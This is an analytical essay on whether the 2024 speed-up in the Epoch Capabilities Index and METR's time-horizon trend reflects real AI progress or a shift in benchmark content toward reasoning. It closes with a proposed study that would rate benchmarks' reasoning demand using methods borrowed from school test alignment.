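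The actual data contain both kinds of link, so the fit probably corrects for some of the shift but not all of it. The ADeLe results also suggest the correction is incomplete, because knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while reasoning training helped even some small models. Differences between large and small models are therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning training should raise scores on the newer tests.

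### The evidence from discrimination

Lewis ran Epoch's code and found that benchmarks released from 2024 on have about 1.5 times the average discrimination of earlier ones. The published index uses regularization, a penalty that pulls extreme estimates toward zero when the data are sparse. Without this penalty, the ratio is about 2.

This is what Lewis would expect if the axis had rotated. If newer tests reward the skills that are improving fastest, scores on them should climb steeply from one generation of models to the next. Some of that climb would appear in the fit as higher discrimination and the rest as faster growth in capability, but only the faster growth would make the index's trend steeper. The fit would also show higher discrimination if it had completely corrected for the shift.

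Lewis grants this and calls his evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may simply separate models more sharply, for example because their items are closer together in difficulty. The fit could then capture this accurately and still estimate the models' capabilities correctly. Tests that require more steps in sequence would also have steeper curves, even if they measured the same skill.

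He also grants that the difference in discrimination may come from the choice of models. Most models in the data are fairly recent, with index scores around 150. Nearly all the scores on an old, easy test may fall between 95% and 99%, which makes it hard to estimate how steep the test's curve is in the middle. A very hard test has the same problem near 0%. The fit may therefore give both kinds of test a low discrimination. Since the easy ones are usually old, the newer tests would have a higher average even if the axis had never moved.

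The estimated size of the difference is also rough. Lewis compared simple averages before and after an arbitrary date, without giving more weight to tests that more models had taken. He had to look up some release dates himself, and it isn't always clear whether a revised test should count as new. He did not refit the index separately on older and newer benchmarks, because the smaller datasets might be too noisy to show a real acceleration.

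Regularization could also matter on its own. If newer tests really have twice the discrimination of older ones and the penalty reduces this to 1.5 times, the fit will require larger differences in capability to explain the same scores. Unless something else in the fit offset the error, the gaps between newer models could then be about a third too large relative to the gaps between older ones, and steady progress would appear to speed up by a factor of about 1.3. A refit without the penalty would show how much of the acceleration remains, but Lewis reports only how the discriminations changed. He thinks the penalty is probably too mild to matter much.

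### Evidence that progress really sped up

The maths index is better evidence of a real acceleration than the ECI, because a shift from general knowledge to mathematics can't explain its steeper trend. The maths index also uses results on individual questions and estimates a discrimination parameter for each, whereas the ECI treats a whole benchmark as one item.

The balance of skills can still change within mathematics. Lewis points out that MATH Level 5, the only one of the maths index's main tests from before 2024, has 30% to 40% lower discrimination than the later ones. He also thinks the index's trend bends less than the ECI's, as you would expect if the balance of skills shifted less, though he admits he may be seeing what he wants to see.

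But FrontierMath also requires far more knowledge than MATH, so the later mathematics tests may not have shifted the weight toward reasoning. If knowledge was the slower-growing skill, as in the invented example, giving it more weight would have slowed the maths index. The maths result therefore fits a real acceleration in mathematics somewhat better than it fits axis rotation.

DeepSeek's models give more direct evidence that training for reasoning caused a sudden gain. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored 133.1 on the ECI. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3 and released less than a month later, scored 139.7. Their 90% intervals do not overlap, and the 6.6-point gain is nearly as large as a year of progress at the pace before April 2024. According to estimates that Epoch AI cites, R1 took only about 18% more total computing power to train than V3.

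The two models came out so close together that changes in the available tests can't explain much of this gain. That makes it hard to believe the extreme version of the rotation argument, in which every skill improved steadily through 2024. But the size of the gain still depends on how heavily the tests weight reasoning, so the index can exaggerate how general a real improvement was. In the invented example, if R1's training had raised only reasoning, by 10 points, the index would have risen by 2 points with the older weights and by 7 with the newer ones.

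Ho and colleagues also checked whether developers' choice of tests inflated the scores. Among benchmarks from 2024 and later, they compared those that at least one major developer had reported with those that none had. Models' estimated capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is less than three months of progress at the average pace and small enough to arise by chance. This is evidence that the gains were not confined to tests that developers chose to report. It does not rule out axis rotation, because the tests that no major developer reported may also emphasize programming and multistep tasks.

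In another check, they randomly dropped some of the benchmarks and refitted the scale 100 times. The typical pace of progress hardly changed, at 0.54 units a year compared with 0.55 for the full set. But a random selection has roughly the same mix of skills as the full set, so it would also preserve any change in that mix over time. A more informative check would drop benchmarks according to how much reasoning they require, but someone would first have to rate them.

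The simulations behind the 38% false-alarm rate have a similar gap. Ho and colleagues gave each simulated model a single capability, so the simulations could not include a shift from one skill to another. The true risk of a false alarm may be higher than 38%.

METR's time horizon also began growing faster, but Lewis argues that the transition between two sets of tasks in METR's suite could have produced a similar acceleration. If he is right, the agreement between the two trends is weaker evidence than it seems.

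### Why WeirdML did not speed up

WeirdML is a single test, so its mixture of skills changes much less than that of a large collection of tests. Lewis therefore treats it as something like a negative control. If the ECI sped up because its tests changed, progress on WeirdML should not have sped up. That progress did continue in a straight line after reasoning models arrived.

He also points to WeirdML's low discrimination, but this is a weaker argument. Constant low discrimination only makes scores climb more slowly. If the underlying skill suddenly began to improve twice as fast, the trend in estimated capability should still steepen, though random variation would make the change harder to see.

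Epoch AI suggests instead that WeirdML tests skills that developers had not trained models for. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools, unlike in recent reinforcement learning settings. If so, progress could have sped up on ordinary programming tasks and in mathematics but not on WeirdML.

There may also be too little data to show a change, since Epoch has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. Suppose five record-setting models came out at regular intervals over that year, and their scores varied by about 2 points around a line that rises 8 points a year. The 95% interval for the slope would then run from about 0 to 16 points a year. If progress later rose to 14 points a year, the early data could not rule out that it had been that fast all along.

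WeirdML therefore does little to show which explanation is right, though it is evidence against the claim that all of AI's abilities sped up together. On Epoch's explanation, developers made faster progress in the areas they trained for, and the index's tests happened to cover those areas well. Epoch warns that the acceleration may not extend beyond mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers and reward correct ones. Epoch's explanation is close to Lewis's view that the index gives extra weight to what reasoning models do best, but Epoch believes that those skills did begin to improve faster.

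A fixed test could better separate the two explanations if it covered skills that developers had trained for and had several years of results from before September 2024. Models' scores would also have to stay well away from 0% and 100% throughout. Few tests meet these conditions, because a test easy enough for the models of 2022 was usually too easy by 2025. Epoch says the main limit on its analysis is the shortage of benchmarks that span enough generations of models.

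## METR's software tasks and the time horizon

Programming tests have moved from short tasks toward longer ones. In HumanEval (2021), a model writes a single function from a short description. In SWE-bench, it receives the code of a large open-source project, such as the plotting library matplotlib, and a problem to fix. Newer tests such as DeepSWE and MirrorCode involve longer projects. A longer task can require more reasoning, but also more reading, typing and looking things up.

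METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled human. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. The trend in time horizons also became steeper in 2024. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis suspects that a change in the tests caused this, as he does for the Epoch Capabilities Index. His argument is easier to check for METR's trend because METR has published scores for each group of tasks and has measured several models on two versions of its test.

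### The tasks and the human times

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon with 170 tasks, nearly all of them from three groups:

| Group | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Choose which of four files is most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Infer from examples how to convert some data files, then write a program that does it (56 minutes) |
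| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Write faster code for a calculation on a graphics processor |

METR timed people differently for each group of tasks. Its own staff did the SWAA tasks in a web app that started the clock only after they had read the general instructions. For HCAST, METR hired professionals averaging about five years of experience and paid bonuses for success and speed. It then took the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours would give two hours. Researchers estimated the times for 21 HCAST tasks. For RE-Bench, METR fixed the time at eight hours, and a model had to match the average score people reached in about that long.

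### From success rates to a time horizon

Each model tries each task about eight times. METR then fits this curve to the model's results:

P = σ(α(log h − log t))

P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The slope α shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average slope of about 0.6. With logarithms to base 2, this means that doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would then succeed on 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

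The curve has the same S-shape as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but METR bases each task's difficulty on how long it takes humans instead of estimating it from models' scores. METR also fits one slope per model, so the formula has no separate discrimination for short and long tasks. If long tasks separate models more sharply than short ones, each model's slope is a compromise between the two kinds of task.

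METR (2026) warns that the time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently. The hours are how long a task takes a person, and a model may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

### The seam between seconds and minutes

According to Lewis, the SWAA tasks make up roughly the first 25% of the total score, and progress speeds up just past that point. If an HCAST task is a chain of atomic actions, errors compound, so a gain in reliability that barely changes the SWAA score could greatly raise the HCAST score. A series of models that improved steadily would then appear to speed up as it moved from the SWAA tasks to the HCAST tasks.

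Kwa and colleagues report success rates for each group, which make it possible to check when this happened:

| Model | Release | SWAA | HCAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 40% | 0% (assumed) |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 98% | 23% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 100% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 98% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | June 2024 | 100% | 38% |
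| o1 | December 2024 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 100% | 58% |

The jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 fits Lewis's argument well. A model that gets 95% of atomic actions right would solve 1% of tasks that require about 90 of them in a row. At 98% per action, it would solve about 16%, not far from GPT-4's 23%.

But this jump came in March 2023, a year too early to explain an acceleration in 2024. GPT-4 solved nearly all the SWAA tasks and almost a quarter of the HCAST tasks, so its total score was already well above 25%. HCAST scores then hardly moved for more than a year before they began to climb quickly, and that change happened entirely within the HCAST tasks.

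Kwa and colleagues also fitted a trend to HCAST and RE-Bench alone, using models from 2023 to 2025. The horizon doubled every 172 days, compared with 207 days for all tasks and all models since 2019. Lewis counts the steeper trend in his favour, but it excludes the older models as well as the SWAA tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 165 days for models since 2023 on the original suite with SWAA included. That figure also covers some later models, but it suggests that the choice of years made the trend steeper and that dropping SWAA made little difference.

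When Kwa and colleagues kept only the models from 2024, still without SWAA, the horizon doubled about every three months. The seam between SWAA and the other tasks can't have caused this speedup, because the data exclude SWAA. However, there were few models, and just two from 2023, so the size of the speedup is very uncertain. The seam is still a plausible reason for the slower growth before 2023, but not a good explanation for the speedup in 2024.

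A broader version of Lewis's argument holds up better against this test. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored 100% on SWAA, to the nearest percent, but they scored 23% and 58% on HCAST. Tiny differences in reliability per step could produce that gap, and SWAA is too easy to show them. Kwa and colleagues' review of failed attempts suggests another cause. In 12 of 31 failures, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed, while o1 did this in only two of 32. A single-step task can't test whether a model recovers from its mistakes, so only the longer tasks on METR's scale measure that ability.

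### How sharply long tasks separate models

Lewis cites Ord's now withdrawn model of a constant failure rate, or constant hazard, as a reason to expect higher discrimination on longer tasks. Here are the success rates it predicts for a model with a one-hour horizon, next to those from METR's curve with a slope of 0.6:

| Human time for the task | METR's curve | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% | 87% |
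| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

Under constant hazard, raising a model's horizon from 30 minutes to an hour would multiply its odds of success by about 2 on a 12-minute task and by about 17 on a four-hour task. Long tasks would separate models much more sharply than short ones, as Lewis expects. With METR's curve, the odds rise by a factor of 1.8 for both tasks.

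Measured success rates fall more gradually than constant hazard predicts. Under constant hazard, the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time would be about a third of its 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found values between a quarter and a sixth. A mixture of easy and hard tasks at each length could flatten the overall curve, so the curves for individual tasks may still be steep. But the sharper separation is hard to see in the suite as a whole. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tried giving all models the same slope, which predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any other version METR tried. If HCAST had much higher discrimination than SWAA, a single slope should have done worse for models at different points on the scale, although most of these models were already well past SWAA.

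Lewis finds further support in an odd result from the same analysis. METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's record to show success on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Failures on very easy tasks had flattened the original fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% later. The new curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

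Lewis attributes the flatter curve to low discrimination in SWAA. METR suggests that models occasionally fail even very easy tasks. A curve with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 predicts a failure rate of only about 0.07% on a ten-second task, so even rare failures have a large effect on the fit. The change also covered HCAST tasks of one to 15 minutes, so the result can't show whether the seam was responsible.

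### The same models on a different set of tasks

In January 2026, METR released a new version of its suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and revised 53, for a new total of 228. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR estimated new horizons for 14 models, which shows how far the results depend on the choice of tasks:

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
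|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

Older models look weaker on the new suite and newer ones look stronger. Between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old tasks and 6.5 times on the new ones, although the models and their release dates are the same. The trends therefore differ too:

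| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changes, partly because METR reused the old horizons for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. In the other rows, progress looks about a quarter faster with the new suite.

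The comparison is imperfect because METR also changed the software that runs the tests, and the two trends use slightly different sets of models. But three models had almost the same horizons on the new tasks with either software. METR also tested the first GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software, so the software change can't explain that model's 35% drop. METR concludes that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

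The new suite gives Lewis some support, because it shows that changing the tasks can speed up the trend even when the models stay the same. But the 2024 acceleration appears on both suites, with the horizon growing about 1.5 times as fast since 2024 as since 2023. Nobody seems to have rated whether the added tasks demand more reasoning than the old ones, so the faster trend could reflect reasoning, familiarity with certain kinds of code, or errors in the human completion times.

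### Uncertainty at the top of the scale

These horizons predate a correction in March 2026. METR's fit included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. METR found that removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with smaller effects on earlier models. The correction has little effect on the long trend, since lowering Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% would remove only about a third of a doubling from the 6.5 doublings between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

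The choice of tasks matters more for the newest models. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of almost 12 hours on the whole suite but 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the publicly available tasks. Most of this nearly five-hour difference came from a few RE-Bench research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine.

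Human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and researchers estimated the rest. METR calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. Researchers probably overestimated the times for the tasks with the longest ratings, which would inflate the horizons of the best models.

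METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the new suite as nearly saturated. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A change in the trend above that level would therefore be weak evidence that the pace of AI progress had changed.

### What human time includes besides reasoning

METR's results on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench problems, show how much a trend can depend on the human completion times used. Kwa and colleagues used annotators' estimates of how long each problem would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. The time horizon on these problems doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon grew about sixfold on METR's tasks and about 62-fold on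 SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-bench Verified's annotators seem to have underestimated how long the easy problems take. METR had people try four that were supposed to take less than 15 minutes, and the problems took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Weak models solve mostly easy problems, so estimates that are too short lower those models' horizons and make later progress look faster. SWE-bench Verified could therefore show a steeper trend even if its problems demanded no more reasoning than METR's.

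Kwa and colleagues also watched recordings of 50 attempts at METR's tasks. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves how to do things like set up a network connection. SWAA times exclude most of this overhead, so they are not quite comparable with the times for these tasks.

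Familiarity with the code also affects how long a task takes. One job from METR's own work, adding simple comments to ten files, took the code's maintainers less than five minutes and an outside professional 93 minutes. The models METR tested almost never produced a usable solution, so the outsider's time better reflected how hard the job was for them, even though the job required little reasoning.

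A change that makes a task take humans longer can also make it easier for a model. In one task, the solver had to find a fact in a collection of papers. METR replaced the file names with meaningless ones and removed the name of the relevant report from the question. The average human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the report was called "ARA report", and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more widely.

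Lewis raises a problem that would remain even if the times were accurate. He argues that the time a person needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty relative to their ability. Each doubling of the horizon would then be the same gain in ability, and an exponential trend would mean steady improvement. He cites research on human response times. He also points out that on a linear scale, the update from Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, with 719, would implausibly count for more than all earlier progress in AI. This is a good reason to use a logarithmic scale, as Epoch AI did when it tested for an acceleration, but the bend in 2024 appears on that scale too.

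### Messiness and other properties of the tasks

If human time leaves out something that makes tasks hard for models, models should do predictably better on some tasks than on others of the same length. Kwa and colleagues tested this with "messiness", a count of how many of 16 features a task has that are common in real work but rare in tests. These include an environment that changes by itself, mistakes the solver can't undo, and no way to check an answer. Two contractors and a researcher labeled the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. By comparison, writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

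Among HCAST tasks, each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length predicted. Messiness ratings explained about a quarter of the variation in success rate that length did not explain. Messier tasks also tended to be longer, so some of the apparent effect of length may come from messiness.

Only a few of the features involve reasoning directly, such as working out whether one's own action caused an effect. The raters also chose features they expected models of the time to struggle with, which could exaggerate the relationship. Kwa and colleagues give no figure for how often the raters agreed.

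Messiness did not seem to affect the pace of improvement. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier half of the tasks and the tidier half. A shift toward messier tasks would lower scores, but there is no sign that it would have changed the trend.

In 2026, a researcher with access to METR's task data tested a wider range of task properties. The researcher had GPT-5.4 explore each HCAST and RE-Bench task and rate it on about 25 factors, most of them yes-or-no questions. The factors included whether a solver could check its score with little effort, whether the task resembled common training material, and whether it required new ideas. The researcher then compared the ratings with how much better or worse four recent models did than their time horizons predicted.

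Only one factor, whether a solver could succeed by combining known approaches, had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. The effect was barely significant, and on only one of three measures. This is weak evidence against the idea that reasoning demand matters. The comparison controlled for task length, so it would miss any reasoning demand that grows with length. The ratings came from one language model with limited human checks, and errors in the human times could have hidden real effects. The researcher still believes that models do unusually well on some kinds of task, and suspects that several overlapping causes make the pattern hard to describe.

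### Time horizons in other fields

METR also estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks, including some outside software. On science questions, contest mathematics and competitive programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar pace. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

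Many of the human completion times behind these results are rough estimates. For problems in the style of the AIME mathematics exam, for example, a METR researcher who had taken the exam assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. The similar growth rates are some evidence that METR's software tasks are not unusual, but they can't establish whether the trend changed modestly in a single year.

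The comparison is more useful for showing when the time people need for a task predicts a model's success. On LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, success fell steeply as that time rose. METR suspects that the longer problems are also harder in other ways. On the GPQA science exam, the relationship weakened as models improved, and the best models did about as well on questions that take people a long time as on quick ones.

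The length of a video is an even poorer guide to difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suggests that a longer video does not add many steps, because the question about it stays the same length. For example, identifying the colour of a car in the last scene requires no more inference after an hour of film than after a minute.

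## The proposed test: rate every benchmark and refit the trend

Rating the benchmarks should help show whether a shift toward reasoning tests caused the 2024 acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lewis suggested this in the comments under *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, after a reader asked what evidence could settle whether he was right.

The reader had proposed three checks. The first was to refit the index with a different shape of curve. The second was to score each model only on benchmarks that predate it, so that tests designed around new models could not affect the result. The third was to let a benchmark's discrimination differ between models released before it and those released after.

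Lewis guessed that the acceleration would survive a different curve and shrink only slightly with older benchmarks. He would not treat its survival as proof that progress had sped up, but he would see its disappearance under a different curve as much stronger evidence against a speed-up. He was more concerned that the index uses the same curve shape for every benchmark, varying only its position and steepness. A rise in score from 27% to 50% therefore represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%, on both chess puzzles and science questions. He suggested using simulated data to check whether small differences in shape could produce a large false acceleration.

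Finally, he suggested scoring every benchmark for how much multistep reasoning it requires. Researchers could then check whether the scores rise with release date, whether they correlate with discrimination, and whether the 2024 break disappears once the index corrects for them.

Nobody seems to have published such a study. The ADeLe ratings are the most suitable starting point, but they leave out most of the tests that models had mastered by 2024. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, come close to one part of it. They found four groups of MMLU-Pro questions on which the same models tend to do well. They used GPT-5 to describe what the questions in each group had in common, then revised its labels. They concluded that the groups reflect kinds of higher-level reasoning, which would support the claim that MMLU-Pro demands more reasoning than MMLU. But at least two of the groups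 seem to require little reasoning. The researchers labeled one "domain-specific recall and simple reasoning", and a typical question from another asks what "hypothesis testing" means.

### How schools rate their tests

American states have had experts rate school tests in a similar way since around the turn of the century. They use a method that Norman Webb developed to check whether a test is as demanding as the state's learning objectives. Reviewers give each objective and each test item a depth-of-knowledge level from 1 to 4. Webb (2006), in *Alignment Analysis of Reading Standards and Assessments*, describes the levels for reading:

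| Level | What the pupil has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recall a detail or use a simple skill | Find a word's meaning in a dictionary |
| 2 | Process the text beyond recalling it | Predict a logical outcome from a passage |
| 3 | Reason, plan and support an answer | Explain how an author's purpose affects the interpretation of a text |
| 4 | Apply higher-order thinking to a new and usually long task | Combine and analyse information from several sources |

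Extra time does not raise an item's level if the work is only repetitive. A benchmark study would need the same rule, or a long list of easy sums would count as a demanding reasoning problem.

Five reviewers applied these levels to the Illinois reading objectives and tests for grades 3 to 8 (about ages 8 to 14). The share of objectives at level 3 rose from 15% in grade 3 to 36% in grade 8. But in grades 4 and 7, too many of the literature items were at level 2, although most of the objectives they were meant to test were at level 3. The items in a new AI benchmark could also be at a lower level than its makers describe, so raters should read the items themselves.

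Two reviewers gave an item the same level between 65% and 75% of the time, depending on the grade. Webb also reports intraclass correlations of 0.81 to 0.88, which estimate the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items. If these values describe the average of all five reviewers, a single reviewer's reliability would be only about 0.46 to 0.59, which is a good reason to use several raters. Webb, Herman and Webb found that agreement varied widely, and that tests matched the objectives less well once they accounted for disagreement.

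Raters can also discuss the items they disagree on. Russell and Moncaleano (2020), in *Examining the Impact of a Consensus Approach to Content Alignment Studies*, tried this on 12 Massachusetts tests, with seven to nine teachers rating each one. When fewer than 70% of the teachers agreed on an item's level, they discussed it and could change their ratings. They discussed 3 to 15 items per test. Discussion raised agreement on every test but had little effect on the overall verdict for 11 of the 12. Some of the new agreement may have come from teachers deferring to a persuasive colleague, so a benchmark study should calculate reliability from the ratings made before discussion.

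### How a changing test distorts growth

Schools also combine different tests into one scale, called a vertical scale, to compare pupils from several grades who each take their own grade's test. Lewis considers this the closest human counterpart to Epoch's index. He notes that some methods of building the scale make children seem to learn ever faster and others make them seem to slow down, with little evidence for which is right. The index also has much less data, with about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, while a human test may draw on hundreds of items and thousands of people.

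The skills that school tests measure change from grade to grade, which researchers call construct shift. Martineau (2006), in *Distorting Value Added*, showed mathematically that this shift distorts estimates of how much teachers contribute to their pupils' growth. An effective teacher can look ineffective because the pupils are outside the range that their grade's test measures well. A teacher can also get credit or blame for a previous teacher's work.

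A simplified example shows how the second distortion arises. Suppose a mathematics score combines calculation, C, and problem solving, P. The grade 3 test gives problem solving a weight of 0.2, and the grade 4 test gives it 0.6. If C and P are a pupil's skills at the end of grade 3, and ΔC and ΔP are the gains during grade 4, the measured growth is:

growth = 0.4ΔC + 0.6ΔP + 0.4(P − C)

The last term depends only on what the pupil could do before grade 4 began. Its multiplier, 0.4, is how much the weight of problem solving changed between the two tests.

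| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation at the end of grade 3 | 50 | 50 |
| Problem solving at the end of grade 3 | 50 | 60 |
| True gain in each skill during grade 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Score on the grade 3 test | 50 | 52 |
| Score on the grade 4 test | 60 | 66 |
| Measured growth | 10 | 14 |

Both grade 4 teachers taught equally well, but the second appears 40% more effective because an earlier teacher had taught that class problem solving well. A real vertical scale is more complicated than this subtraction, but joining the tests does not remove the problem.

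Martineau identifies one design that avoids it by testing grade 4 content at the end of both grades 3 and 4. The weights are then the same each time, so the last term disappears and both classes show growth of 10.

AI researchers can use this design more freely than schools can, because they can run an old model, unchanged, on a new test years later. They could run models from 2023 to 2026 on one fixed set of benchmarks. The main obstacles are that developers withdraw old models, and that the oldest models may all score near zero on a test hard enough for the newest ones.

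### Choosing and rating the items

Researchers would first draw random items from every benchmark in the index. Forty per benchmark would probably be enough, because if ratings within a benchmark typically vary by one level, the average of 40 has a standard error of about 0.16 levels. Fifty benchmarks would require 2,000 items. ADeLe's human raters took 30 to 60 minutes for 50 questions, so at that speed each person would need 20 to 40 hours to rate all the items on one scale. Long programming tasks would take more time to read.

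Jiang and colleagues have collected more than 225,000 items from 64 datasets, along with models' answers, in a public repository called OpenEval. OpenEval would supply many of the items from older tests. The owners of tests with private problems, such as FrontierMath, would have to share a sample with the raters.

The raters should not see the benchmark's name, its release date or any model's score, because someone who expects newer tests to demand more reasoning may find more steps in them. Webb's method similarly has reviewers work out which objective an item tests without seeing the one its writer intended. Raters would still easily recognise some benchmarks, such as ARC-AGI with its coloured grids. The researchers could ask them to guess each item's release year and check whether the result holds for items whose year the raters could not guess.

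Raters should also see the items in random order. In Massachusetts, each group of teachers rated its lowest grade first and its highest grade last. If raters went through benchmarks from oldest to newest and gradually gave similar items higher ratings, reasoning demand would appear to rise over time.

The rubric has to state which facts the solver already knows, because raters of school science questions had trouble with this. One solution is to attach a short list of these facts to each item and ask raters how much inference remains. A second person could write another list for some items, to show how much the ratings depend on the list. Raters would score required knowledge separately, so that an obscure problem does not automatically count as a demanding one. The scale also has to extend beyond ADeLe's top level of 5+.

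### How large an effect the study could detect

The first analysis would regress each benchmark's average rating on its release date. With 50 benchmarks, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.28, the measured value would pass this threshold about half the time. The true correlation has to be about 0.39 for an 80% chance of detecting the trend.

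Errors in the ratings make this harder. They shrink the expected correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, so with a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.40 × √0.6, or 0.31. The table shows what this does to the chance of a significant result:

| Reliability of the average ratings | Expected correlation | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 83% |
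| 0.82 | 0.36 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 59% |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 33% |

If a single rater's reliability is 0.6 and raters make independent errors, the combined ratings of three raters would have a reliability of 0.82. With only one rater, the study would need about 80 benchmarks to have an 80% chance of success. Averaging over 40 items would also cancel out random mistakes, but it would not correct for a rater who consistently misjudges one type of problem, such as by rating every geometry question too hard.

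These figures hold only if the 50 benchmarks are independent. Several are successors to others or tiers of the same test, so the effective number is smaller. With 40 independent benchmarks, the threshold for significance would rise to 0.31.

A study of this size could therefore miss a real trend. If the measured correlation were 0.10, the 95% interval would run from about −0.18 to 0.37. The result would not be significant, but reasoning demand could still have risen substantially.

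### Comparing the ratings with discrimination

Next, the researchers would compare the ratings with each benchmark's discrimination, since Lewis expects tests that demand more reasoning to separate models more sharply. The two could correlate only because both have risen over time. If each had a correlation of 0.5 with release date and they were otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other would still be 0.25. The researchers should check whether the relationship holds among benchmarks of about the same age. They should also leave out tests on which nearly all scores are close to 0% or 100%, because the discrimination estimates for those tests are unreliable.

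Newer tests may also separate models better because they contain fewer faulty items. Jiang and colleagues measured how strongly models' success on each question correlated with their score on the rest of the test, and found far fewer questions with low or negative correlations in MMLU-Pro than in MMLU. On one such MMLU question, the models that did best on the rest of the test did worse than weaker ones, which can happen when the official answer is wrong. The comparison is imperfect because they used 66 older models for MMLU and 72 newer ones for MMLU-Pro.

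Faulty questions flatten a test's curve by making scores rise less as models improve. Suppose every model gets a fifth of a test's questions wrong because of errors in the answer key. A model that improves from 50% to 80% on the other questions then gains 24 points overall instead of 30. Removing the faulty questions would raise the test's discrimination without making it demand more reasoning, so the raters should also flag questions that look faulty.

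### Refitting the index with a fixed weight on reasoning

The index has no explicit weight on reasoning that someone could hold constant, so the researchers would have to build one in. They could replace each model's single capability with two, knowledge (K) and reasoning (R):

score = σ(α((1 − w)K + wR − D))

As in Epoch's formula, σ is the S-shaped curve, α is the benchmark's discrimination and D is its difficulty. The new term, w, is the benchmark's weight on reasoning, taken from the ratings. If raters gave a benchmark an average of 4 for reasoning and 1 for knowledge, w could be 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. After estimating K and R for every model, the researchers would combine them using the same weights for every year and check whether the trend still bends in 2024.

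They should try several weights. In an earlier example, recall improved by 4 points a year and reasoning by 12, and only the tests changed. In the other, recall still improved by 4 points, but reasoning really sped up from 7.2 to 15.2. The original index would accelerate by the same factor of 1.7 in both cases, but the refitted one would not:

| Fixed weight on reasoning | Acceleration if only the tests changed | Acceleration if reasoning sped up |
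|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | None | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | None | 1.7 times |
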